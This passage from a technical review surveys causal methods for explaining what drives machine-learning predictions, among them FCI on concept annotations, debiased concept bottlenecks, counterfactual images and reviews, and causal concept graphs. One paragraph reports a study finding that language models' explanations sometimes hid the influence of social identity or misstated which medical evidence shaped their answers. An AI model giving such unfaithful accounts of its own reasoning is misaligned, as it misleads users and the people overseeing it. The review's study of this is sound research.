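Changing a concept can change the prediction even if no edge connects them. If body weight causes spurs and spurs raise the grade, weight affects the prediction only through spurs.

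### A triangle that only looked important

Sani and colleagues tested the method on pictures of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. They built a model whose predictions depended only on the two kinds of bar and were right 78% of the time. In their data, horizontal bars and circles both make triangles more likely. For example, when there is no horizontal bar, a circle raises the probability of a triangle from 12% to 33%. They then left horizontal bars out of the annotations, as an analyst might do if they hadn't thought of them.

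Triangles correlated with the prediction, and no annotated shape accounted for the correlation. FCI still ruled out triangles as a cause, using the circles. Pictures with circles contain more triangles, so they would get different predictions on average if triangles affected the prediction, but they do not. The prediction cannot cause triangles either, so only a hidden common cause remains, and FCI drew a triangle ↔ ŷ edge. The vertical bars really were a cause, but FCI could identify them only as a possible one.

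The double-headed edge also indicates that something important is missing from the list, but not what it is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder.

Ordinary feature-importance methods would rate the triangle as important. They can also miss real causes. Sani and colleagues give an example with a version of Shapley values that adjusts for measured confounders. The prediction is

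ŷ = μ₀ Z₁Z₃ + μ₁ Z₁ + μ₂ Z₂

and the analyst has no annotation for Z₃. For a case in which Z₁ has its average value, the correct Shapley value of Z₁ is −½ μ₀ × Cov(Z₁, Z₃), where the covariance measures how strongly the two vary together. If μ₀ is 4 and the covariance is 0.1, that is −0.2. Without Z₃, the analyst gets 0 and concludes that Z₁ did not matter in this case.

### Birds and chest x-rays

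For the bird photographs, Sani and colleagues sorted species into nine broad groups, such as sparrows, and trained a network that named the group correctly 86.6% of the time. They merged the 312 annotated attributes into 26, partly because rare combinations of values leave too few images to test. They then ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often an edge marked each attribute as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were marked most often. Wing colour and tail pattern did not appear to matter, a distinction that heat maps of the same birds could not make.

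This count includes the undecided edges, so a high count means FCI often failed to rule an attribute out. Resampling also shows only how much the result depends on which images happened to be in the dataset. An unannotated attribute that creates a misleading pattern will do so in most resamples.

The chest x-ray experiment used 120 images with pneumonia and 120 without. The network classified 74.5% of 55 test images correctly. Of seven findings taken from radiologists' reports, FCI consistently marked three as causes or possible causes of the network's prediction: infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia.

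The choice of comparison images makes the result less convincing. All 120 came from patients whose reports listed "no findings", so none showed any of the seven findings. Any finding that is common in pneumonia therefore correlates with the predictions of any network that separates the two groups, even by recognising the scanner. FCI could reject the triangle because circles were related to triangles but not to the prediction. Such a pattern is unlikely here because the way the x-rays were selected makes all the findings correlate with pneumonia.

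### What the tests take for granted

FCI assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because of the causal structure, not because two effects cancel. Suppose good service raises a restaurant score by 0.3 directly but also makes diners expect more of the food, which lowers the score by 0.3. Service and score are then uncorrelated, so FCI deletes the edge between them even though service is a cause. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, point out that exact cancellation is very unlikely in theory but approximate cancellation can occur in modest samples. They recommend treating the graphs as candidate hypotheses.

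FCI treats a non-significant test as evidence of independence, so with too few images it deletes edges that belong in the graph. The x-ray dataset had 240 images for seven yes-or-no findings, which have 128 possible combinations. For the birds, Sani and colleagues had FCI condition on at most four attributes at a time. Four attributes with five values each, as back pattern has, would still have 625 combinations for 3,538 photographs.

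The built-in constraint is safe when the final variable is a prediction, but it can fail when that variable is a real outcome. Salgado and colleagues apply a similar rule to tables of data, where the final variable is an outcome such as whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*. Nothing in their passenger data is likely to be an effect of survival. In their other dataset the outcome is diabetes, which raises blood glucose, so the rule could force the arrow between the two to point the wrong way.

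As with the swollen knee, even a correct edge describes only how the model behaves. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that changing a model's input also reveals a direct cause of the real outcome under certain conditions, one of which is that no input is an effect of the outcome. That condition fails in the causal structure that Sani and colleagues assume, where the findings on an x-ray are effects of the disease.

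### The label as an instrument

Circles were useful in the shape experiment because they varied independently of the hidden bars. Economists use variables of this kind, called instruments, to measure effects that a confounder obscures. Suppose a school wants to know how much an hour of tutoring raises test scores. Motivated pupils attend more tutoring and also score higher for other reasons. In an invented example, a lottery decides how many hours each pupil is offered, and

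hours = lottery + motivation

score = 2 × hours + 3 × motivation

where lottery and motivation are independent and vary by the same amount. Regressing scores on hours suggests that an hour is worth 3.5 points, because it credits tutoring with part of the effect of motivation. Two-stage regression first predicts each pupil's hours from the lottery alone. These predicted hours contain no trace of motivation. Regressing scores on them gives the correct answer, 2.

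Bahadori and Heckerman apply this idea to training a concept bottleneck rather than auditing a black box. They suspect that the concept labels are contaminated. One photograph shows a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird, in greenish light, and the annotator was certain that its back was green. The light affected both the pixels and the label, so a model trained on such photographs may learn to report a green back whenever the light is greenish.

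Their equations separate the recorded concept labels c from the clean concepts d:

d = f₁(y) + ε

c = d + h(u)

Here f₁(y) is what the species contributes, ε is random variation, and h(u) is the distortion from a hidden confounder u, such as the light. If u and ε are both independent of the species y, then averaging the labels within a species gives

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + E[ε]

The last two terms are the same for every species, so differences between species averages reflect only f₁(y). The label y plays the part of the lottery. The method has four steps:

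1. Estimate E[c | y]. For the birds, this is the average annotation for each species.
2. Train the concept encoder to predict those averages from the image, along with its uncertainty.
3. Train the label predictor on concept values drawn from the encoder's predictions.
4. To explain a prediction, subtract each concept's average over all images and rank the concepts by what remains.

On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the ordinary method's concept estimates stayed biased no matter how many examples it had. The debiased estimates were closer to the true concepts, and when the confounder and the label also affected separate directions in the data, they became essentially perfect as the sample grew.

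Bahadori and Heckerman compared how well the image and the species each predicted the 312 bird concepts. The image was the better predictor for 112 of them. (This count is unrelated to the 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues selected.) The ten with the largest gap were all colours of the back or upper tail, such as "green back" and "pink upper tail", which lighting and surroundings can easily distort. With debiasing, the right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. For the cormorant, the debiased model gave "green back" 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

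They also ran a remove-and-retrain test. They set the concepts that a method ranked as least important for each image to zero, then retrained the label predictor on the modified data and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing the first few concepts should reduce accuracy only slightly. Relative to its starting accuracy, the debiased model did better than the ordinary one throughout, and both still had reasonable accuracy with 95% of the concepts removed. However, the removed concepts differed from image to image, so the pattern of zeros could itself help the retrained predictor identify the species.

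### One concept profile for every species

Image and species can differ as predictors because birds of one species vary, and not only because of confounding or noise. Male and female birds of one species can differ in colour, and so can young and adult birds. An image shows this variation, which the species name leaves out. In the equations, the variation belongs to ε, which is part of the clean concept d. Averaging within a species removes ε along with the confounder, so the method loses part of the concept it is meant to recover.

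This changes what the concept scores mean. Every training image of a species now has the same 312 target values. If the encoder minimises squared error, the best it can do is to work out how likely each species is and average their profiles:

score = Σ P(species | image) × species average

Suppose two species have averages of 0.1 and 0.9 for "green back". If the encoder gives the first species a probability of 80% and the second 20%, the score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, whether the back in the photograph is green, brown or out of view. The score describes a typical member of the species the encoder predicts, which is a form of leakage. Two species whose backs are never green can have averages of 0.07 and 0.12 because of annotators' mistakes, and that difference helps the label predictor tell them apart.

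The problem is worse with fewer classes. A yes-or-no label such as melanoma has only two profiles, so every score is a fixed function of a single number, the probability of melanoma. The scores therefore cannot show that one image looks malignant because of its colour and another because of its border.

Koh and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they gave every bird the majority label of its species. Bahadori and Heckerman compared their method with a bottleneck trained on individual annotations, which are noisy, so much of the gain in accuracy could come from averaging out annotators' mistakes rather than from removing confounding.

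The assumption most likely to fail is that the confounder is independent of the label. In Amazon Science's plain-language article *Improving explainable AI's explanations*, Bahadori gives the example of birds with spoon-shaped bills, which photographers usually photograph on water, so that a model associates water with the bill. But bill shape depends on the species, so the presence of water does too. Suppose water in the picture raises the recorded score for a spoon-shaped bill by 0.3, and that 90% of ducks but only 10% of starlings appear on water. The species averages are then too high by 0.27 and 0.03, which leaves a false difference of 0.24 that more photographs will not reduce. The method can remove a greenish cast that affects all species equally, but many of the shortcuts that worry auditors, such as a clinic with many severe cases, are correlated with the label.

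An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the variable under study. A lottery that also gave its winners free textbooks would overstate the effect of tutoring. In Bahadori and Heckerman's graph, the label also affects the image directly, because the concept list may be incomplete. They first let the concepts explain as much as possible, then fit the direct path to the remainder. This method can therefore attribute the influence of unlisted image properties to the concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that debiased concepts can never be complete, because the image may also predict the label through spurious correlations that debiasing is meant to remove.

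### Auditing with many correlated concepts

Neither method works well with dozens of correlated concepts and only a few hundred annotated images, a common situation in medicine. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) addresses this by measuring how much of the variance in a network's activations each concept explains. It includes the true label among the explanatory variables, so that a concept is not credited merely for correlating with the label. When several variables could explain the same variance, the method assigns all of it to the one most strongly related to the activations.

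This rule reduces false alarms. If an activation depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex, then income alone appears to explain 36% of the variance, but it explains none once sex is accounted for. However, the rule splits credit unevenly between correlated concepts that are equally important. If the activation is the sum of two such concepts with a correlation of 0.6, the rule attributes 80% of the variance to whichever ranks first and 20% to the other.

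In a simulation with 100 concepts, 15 of which influenced the networks, Rane and colleagues measured each method's error on a scale from 0 to 1. For the layer just before the output, ICON had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. For the output itself, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. An auditor who sees only predictions would gain little from using ICON instead of ordinary regression.

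They also audited a skin-cancer network for an artificial microscope border that had never appeared in its training images. As they made the border more common in the melanoma test images, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers.

ICON suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on sex. The network's accuracy was 60.0%, but a network retrained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking reached only 53.3%, where chance is 50%. Some of that drop could come from the smaller training set. For a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, a probe ranked employment status as the most important concept, while ICON gave it almost no importance. Rane and colleagues then ran the kind of test FCI relies on, using data from 3,738 participants.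 They tested whether each of eight concepts was independent of the prediction, given age and the other seven. They found a dependence only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, and none for employment status.

The ICON paper describes the method as observational and leaves open when its results can be read causally. Unlike FCI, ICON has no symbol for a hidden common cause. It does report the variance that no listed concept explains, about 22% for the age network's output, but this can mean either a missing concept or a nonlinear relationship.

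### Changing a concept when the model sees only pixels

All these methods infer what a change would do without making one. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) cites a theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. FCI avoids this limit only by adding assumptions such as faithfulness. With an image classifier, one can instead change the picture and run the model again.

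Sani and colleagues mention an informal test of this kind. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand beige, the label changed to "monocular". The change suggests that skin colour affected the label, if the recolouring altered nothing else the model responds to.

That proviso is hard to satisfy because many different pictures could show the same bird with rounder wings, and the model may respond differently to each. The new picture should also show whatever else the changed concept would cause. Sani and colleagues propose, but did not carry out, a check of their results using x-rays altered to show effusion in a physiologically realistic way, with only the changes that effusion would cause.

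Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change one property of an image in small steps and record the prediction at each step. They trained one network on cats and dogs of all colours, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. The second network was right 94% of the time on similar pictures and 46% when the colours were swapped. In their example of a dog, gradually darkening the fur changed the predictions of both biased networks, while the unbiased one kept predicting "dog". Their summary score, the average size of the change in prediction per step, was similar across the three networks for fur colour, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. It was far lower for background brightness, at 0.0006 or less.

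Such an experiment doesn't need to assume faithfulness or have a complete list of concepts. It applies to one picture, whereas FCI describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. However, it relies on the editor to change only the intended concept. If darkening the fur also darkens the room, the measured change includes the room's effect, and someone has to look at the edited pictures to notice.

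## How is the effect of a concept on a prediction measured?

Goyal and colleagues call the average effect of a concept on the prediction, E[ŷ | do(C = 1)] − E[ŷ | do(C = 0)], the causal concept effect, or CaCE. It describes a model's behaviour over many inputs. Abraham and colleagues use a version for a single case x:

individual effect = ŷ(x with the concept changed) − ŷ(x)

The average can be zero even when every individual effect is large. In the earlier example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts, p and q, is present. If q is present half the time, adding p raises the prediction as often as it lowers it, so p has a CaCE of 0. Bjøru and colleagues instead calculate a probability of sufficiency, which is how often adding the concept would produce the outcome in cases that lack both. For p this is 1, because a case with neither p nor the label also lacks q.

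Measuring a concept's effect requires running the model on two inputs that differ only in that concept, and the second input is hard to obtain. For example, nobody has a photograph of the same street at the same moment without the car. Goyal and colleagues doubt that statistical adjustment can usually replace the second input, because nobody can list every confounder between a concept and an image. Their definition of a concept's effect assumes that someone could change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts such as "day" and "night".

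### Generated images

Goyal and colleagues generate the missing image with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code plus labels for the class and the concept. They train it on the classifier's own training data and then estimate effects in two ways. In the first, they decode random codes with the concept label on and then off, and average the difference in the classifier's output. In the second, they encode a real image, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the classifier's outputs for the real and generated images. Only the second method gives an effect for a particular image.

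Both methods were tested on images that could be edited exactly. Some showed red or green bars, and others were photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The last column of the table gives the average prediction for images with the concept minus the average for images without it, with no intervention on the concept.

| Images | Concept's frequency in the two classes | True effect | Random codes | Real images | Simple comparison |
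|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Estimates from random codes were close to the true effect every time. Estimates that started from real images recovered only about half of the effect when concept and class nearly coincided, and almost none of it for the bars at 99% and 50%, possibly because the code for a red bar still contains some of the colour, so flipping the label only partly recolours the bar.

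The causal claim depends on the decoder changing the concept and nothing else. But the decoder learns from the same confounded images as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it is given the label "bicycle". Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class label has a large effect and that a random label has none. On coloured digits, the class label's effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the random label's was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, but they could still be wrong if both checks pass.

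### Representations that forget a concept

CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021) changes a language model's representation of a text rather than the text itself. The analyst starts from a causal graph of how the texts arose and chooses a concept to study, such as service in restaurant reviews, and a control concept correlated with it, such as food. The analyst then trains the language model further on auxiliary tasks. One task trains a small classifier to predict the service label from the representation, while training the language model to make those predictions fail. Another trains the language model to keep food predictable from the representation. Finally, the analyst trains a new sentiment classifier on the altered representation. The estimated effect is the new classifier's output minus the original classifier's output for the same review.

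This assumes that the representation has lost only information about service, and that the analyst has protected every relevant confounder. Training a new classifier can also distort the estimate. In the restaurant model from earlier, food and service agree in 80% of reviews, so a classifier that cannot detect service can partly infer it from food. Trained on the same scores, it would learn 0.06 + 0.68 × food. For a review that praises both, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. Setting service to a neutral 0.5 in the original formula would lower it to 0.65. The method would therefore give an effect of 0.06 instead of the real 0.15.

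Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) stays closer to the original model. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept of service in the model's representation, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process. Both methods can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they can compare good service with no mention of service, but not with bad service.

### Reviews rewritten by people

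In CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, crowdworkers wrote the missing texts by rewriting existing reviews. Each rewrite had a goal, such as making the service bad or removing any opinion of it. The originals and rewrites together total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of a text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the goal for 99% of the rewrites.

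Averaging over these pairs gives the effect of each aspect on human readers and on a classifier. The classifier is a version of BERT, a widely used language model, trained to predict the star rating. The table shows the change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
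| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. The order is the same, but service moves the classifier about 45% more than it moves readers, and ambiance about 37% more. (The averages may not cover exactly the same reviews.)

The accuracy of these effects depends on the quality of the edits. In one pair from the dataset, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" was rewritten as "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The rewrite was meant to hide the writer's opinion of the ambiance, but it changed the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. The dataset also contains 176 pairs of rewrites in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal. Most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other. That is reassuring for averages, but one star is a wide margin for a single review, given that the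 average effect of noise is 0.72.

### How the explanation methods ranked

CEBaB scores an explanation method by how far its predictions are from the measured effects:

error = average of Dist(real change in output, predicted change in output)

The model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so each change in the output is also a list. Abraham and colleagues use three distances to compare the predicted change with the real one. Cosine distance compares only their directions, the difference in norms compares only their sizes, and L2 distance reflects both. Suppose there are just two ratings and the real change is (−0.4, +0.4). A predicted change of (−0.2, +0.2) has a cosine distance of 0, and the other two distances are 0.28. A predicted change of (+0.4, −0.4) is the right size, so the difference in norms is 0, but its cosine distance is 2, the maximum, and its L2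 distance is 1.13.

For the BERT classifier, no method beat the simple baseline of substituting another real review with the desired aspects, though INLP tied with it on the direction of the effect. S-Learner also did well. It trains a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the aspect labels, then recomputes the prediction with one label changed. Across four types of classifier, S-Learner was marginally better than the baseline on direction in most settings, while the baseline was the best method on the size of the effect. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, the Shapley-value method of Yeh and colleagues, did little or no better than random guesses on direction.

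The ranking partly reflects how much information each method received. The baseline and S-Learner used both the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had neither, and a method that gives the same answer for an improvement and a deterioration in service cannot be right about both. INLP also had neither but still did well on direction. Abraham and colleagues suspect this is because INLP, like the baseline, works directly with the original model.

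The baseline controls for the other three aspects by choosing a review that matches on them, which is a standard way to handle measured confounders. It fails when the reviews also differ in something unlabelled that affects the classifier's prediction, such as complaints about the price.

### A proxy trained on counterfactuals

Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second network to predict how the first would respond to a rewritten review. They start with a copy of the classifier and train it towards two goals:

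proxy(x) ≈ original(x)

proxy(x + marker) ≈ original(x′)

Here x′ is the rewritten review, and the marker is a learned symbol for a change such as "service becomes negative". To explain the prediction for a new review, an analyst adds the marker and reads the proxy's output, without having to rewrite the review.

Another version replaces the marker with a reserved slice of the proxy's activations for each aspect, 192 numbers wide in BERT. To represent a change to bad service, Wu and colleagues run the proxy on another review that complains about the service and copy the service slice from that run into the run on x. The proxy must then match the original model's output for x′. Because the proxy gets information about the change only from this slice, training pushes information about service into it.

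The training pairs came either from human rewrites or from matching real reviews by their aspect labels. The table shows errors for the BERT classifier.

| Method | Training pairs | L2 | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Proxy with marker | matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with marker | human rewrites | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
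| Proxy with copied slice | human rewrites | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

When Wu and colleagues added the human rewrites to S-Learner's training data, its L2 error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. They conclude that the proxies improved because of their training goals, not just the extra data.

The causal claim depends on the training pairs being good counterfactuals and on the proxy generalising from them. CEBaB tests this only in part, since the same pool of crowdworkers wrote the training and test rewrites with the same kinds of goals. The copied slice can also contain information about other aspects. For a review with "friendly waiters" and "delicious pasta", the words that mattered most through the service slice included "friendly" and "waiter", but "delicious", which describes the food, also had an effect.

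### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can write the missing text. Wu and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-3, an early large language model, with example pairs. When the examples were human rewrites, GPT-3 was usually only slightly worse than the best proxy. For an LSTM, an older type of classifier, GPT-3's L2 error was 0.49, lower than the copied-slice proxy's 0.54. When the examples were matched reviews, GPT-3's error rose to 0.76.

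Gat and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, prompt a language model to change one concept in a text and keep the confounding concepts as they are. Because generating counterfactuals for every new text takes a lot of computation, they also use generated counterfactuals to train a matching method that finds real texts to use instead. Both approaches depend on the language model following the instruction exactly. If it changes an applicant's gender to female and also makes her CV sound more junior, the measured effect of gender will include the effect of seniority.

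Human rewrites are an imperfect standard for judging such methods, because the writer has to guess what the text would have said if the concept had been different. The benchmark *LIBERTy* (2026) avoids this guess by starting from a known causal model. Its designers specify equations, with random terms, that determine the concepts behind each text, and a language model writes the text from the resulting values. To create the counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the random terms the same, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have the language model write a new text. The measured effect therefore includes the concept's influence on other concepts, which CEBaB's writers had to leave out.

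*LIBERTy* covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. It tests many explanation methods on five models and finds that the methods still have substantial room for improvement. Proprietary language models were markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. However, the reference effects are exact only under the invented equations, and they depend on the language model expressing each concept as intended.

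In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) test whether language models' explanations name the concepts that affected their answers. A second language model identifies the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change them. A statistical model then estimates each concept's effect from the first model's answers. They compare these effects with the concepts that the first model's explanations cite as influential. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of people's social identities. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

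### Minimal sets of concepts

Changing one concept at a time can miss causes when other concepts are enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a network labels an image "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both a boat and the sea. In an image with all three, removing any single concept leaves the label unchanged, so each has an individual effect of zero.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set (one with no superfluous concepts) that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased. Here the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction, here {harbour, boat} or {harbour, sea}.

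One method takes a network's activations for an image, translates them into CLIP's representation with a linear map, erases concepts there, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. One way to erase concepts is to make the representation perpendicular to each erased concept's vector while preserving its projections onto the other concepts' vectors. Suppose "sea" has the vector (1, 0), "boat" has (0.6, 0.8), and the image's representation is (1, 1), whose projection onto "boat" is 1.4. The only point with no "sea" and the same projection onto "boat" is (0, 1.75), so erasing "sea" also raises the second coordinate from 1 to 1.75. As with steps along a concept vector, the result may not match any real image.

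Checking whether one concept in a vocabulary of 300 is sufficient for a prediction would require testing every combination of the other 299. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. A single run with all the other concepts erased is then enough. They report evidence for the assumption in their models, but it can fail. If "boat" alone gives "ship" and restoring "road" changes the prediction to "truck", the single run will wrongly indicate that {boat} is sufficient.

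The search found an average of over 10,000 sets of concepts, called abductive explanations, per image for satellite pictures of lakes that one network mistook for pasture. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets, and ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image for most of the behaviours studied.

Some of the common sets are strange, such as "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for correctly classified ships. The network may depend on something that resembles a sausage, or the concept vectors and linear maps may be inaccurate. Canizales and colleagues raise the second possibility for VGG, the network with the least plausible explanations. One erasure method often changed VGG's predictions before erasing any concept, because it first rebuilds the activations from the concept vectors.

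### Training for causal alignment

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use causal effects as a training objective. Their CCW-Net adds a concept encoder and a new label predictor to a frozen backbone. The encoder produces a vector for each concept, and the label predictor receives only these vectors. A vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears.

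The training uses ideas from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to divide a treatment's effect among the intermediate variables that transmit it. Here the concept vectors are the intermediate variables. A concept's "separate contribution" is how much the output changes when its vector is added to an empty set.

| Criterion | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| Independence | The separate contributions of all concepts add up to the total effect |
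| Sufficiency | The output with no concepts, plus the separate contributions of those present, equals the correct output |
| Necessity | Switching on an absent concept leaves the output unchanged |

An optional fourth term stops one concept from carrying the contributions of the others. Rountree and colleagues switch on an absent concept by drawing a plausible vector from a generative model they trained on the encoder's outputs.

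This use of "necessity" is unusual, since a necessary cause is normally one whose removal prevents the effect. It also conflicts with what users want from a bottleneck. In the earlier knee formula, severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing, switching the spur on for a knee without one raises the grade by 1.2, and the necessity term penalises this by 1.2² = 1.44. The penalty would disappear only if spurs had no weight, but then the model could not grade knees that have them. Representing concepts as vectors can avoid this conflict, because the "spur" vector drawn for a healthy knee can point in a direction that does not affect the label predictor's output. That may be why the alignment terms helped more when concepts were vectors. With 16 numbers per concept, they raised the share of the effect that passed through present concepts by 8.1 percentage points in a flying task and 11.8 in a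 driving task. With one number per concept, the changes were −0.9 and +2.4 points.

In the flying task, one aircraft follows another, and the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Present concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect in CCW-Net, 88.1% in the same network without the alignment terms, and 50.0% in CW-Net, an earlier design that represents each concept by one number. In the main driving comparison, the figures were 89.8%, 87.5% and 33.1% respectively. Most of the improvement over CW-Net came from the architecture. On bird photographs, CCW-Net scored 91.3% and a concept bottleneck model scored 41.6%. However, neither model had the alignment terms, and about 80% of the test images had also been used to train the backbone.

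The flying figures measure how much a concept's vector alters the output while its label stays the same, not what happens when the concept itself changes. The share for "lead pursuit", for example, comes from comparisons in which the aircraft switches between climbing and diving while "lead pursuit" stays present. In a bottleneck that passed only true yes-or-no values, this effect would be zero for every concept. A high share for present concepts shows that absent ones have little influence, but the present concepts' influence comes from information beyond their labels, which could include leakage.

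Concept accuracy would not have revealed these differences. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the concept labels in the flying task, the share of the effect carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on the two pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. They also added a meaningless placebo concept, which carried 98.2% of the effect without the alignment terms and still carried 28.2% with them.

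Rountree and colleagues state that the effects they measure belong to the wrapper, the new network built around the backbone. The wrapper may not behave like the network it replaces. In the driving task, its mean squared error against the recorded actions was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both completed the task. The error was the same without the alignment terms, so the gap is more likely due to the architecture.

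Causal proxies raise the same issue. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original classifier, because it predicts ratings about as well and its explanations are more accurate for its own predictions. For the LSTM, the copied-slice proxy's explanations had an L2 error of 0.54 for the original and 0.42 for the proxy itself. Someone who deploys the proxy can use its explanations directly, but anyone who keeps the original has to check that both networks respond alike when a concept in the input changes. CEBaB's rewritten reviews allow that check for the proxies, but Rountree and colleagues make no claim about how changes to the input affect the output.

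## What does a causal graph among the concepts add?

A standard concept bottleneck treats its concepts as a flat list, so correcting one score leaves the others unchanged. If a doctor corrects "smoker" from absent to present, the score for "lung damage" does not change, although smoking damages lungs. A flat list can also mislead readers. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that attributes lung cancer to both "smoker" and "cough", which could suggest that coughing less would lower the risk.

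### One correction through three concepts

A structural causal model has an equation for each concept. The equation computes the concept from its direct causes, called its parents, and from an exogenous term that stands for all other influences. Arrows from parents to children form a graph, normally without loops. Take an invented model in which smoking causes lung damage and lung damage causes breathlessness:

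damage = 0.6 × smoker + u₁

breathlessness = 0.8 × damage + u₂

For one patient, the model wrongly sets smoker to 0 and computes u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.1 from the input. Damage is then 0.2 and breathlessness 0.26. When the doctor corrects smoker to 1, damage rises to 0.8 and breathlessness to 0.74. In a flat bottleneck with the same formula for breathlessness, damage would stay at 0.2 and breathlessness at 0.26.

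Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. Suppose another patient smokes and has a damage score of 0.9 and a breathlessness score of 0.8. How breathless would he be if he had never smoked?

1. Work out the exogenous terms that fit this patient: u₁ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08.
2. Replace the value of smoker with 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream: damage is 0.3 and breathlessness 0.32.

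In a causal graph, changing a concept can alter its effects but not its causes. If the doctor corrects the damage score, the smoker score stays the same, because repairing a lung does not change whether the patient smokes. The latent-class model by Park, which treats a correction as evidence, could revise both scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a choice between corrections that change only the final prediction and corrections that also change other concepts.

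### A graph of the model's own reasoning

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) treat the label as one more variable and let the model learn which variables to predict from which others. An encoder gives each variable a pair of vectors, as in concept embedding models. The model also learns a table of arrow strengths, initialised from how well each label predicts the others in the training data. Training removes weak arrows and penalises loops. Each variable's predictor is trained on the true values of its parents. In use, the model predicts the variables without parents from the image, then predicts each remaining variable from its parents.

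A user can set any variable and see what changes downstream, or ask what the model would have predicted for the same image if one variable had been different. The encoder's vectors serve as the exogenous terms in these calculations. The answers describe the model's behaviour, and Dominici and colleagues state that its graph need not match the world. For example, a model may predict smoking from lung cancer, even though smoking causes lung cancer. They argue that an accurate picture of the model's reasoning is enough for some purposes. If a model estimates income from gender, an auditor can see the arrow from gender to income and remove it.

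### A graph meant to match the world

De Felice and colleagues want the graph's arrows to follow real mechanisms. Experts can supply the graph, or a program can build it in two stages. First, a search algorithm looks for the graphs that best fit the concept labels, leaving a link undirected when the data don't determine its direction. A language model then uses retrieved documents to choose a direction for each undirected link or delete it. The model is asked each question ten times, and the most frequent answer is used.

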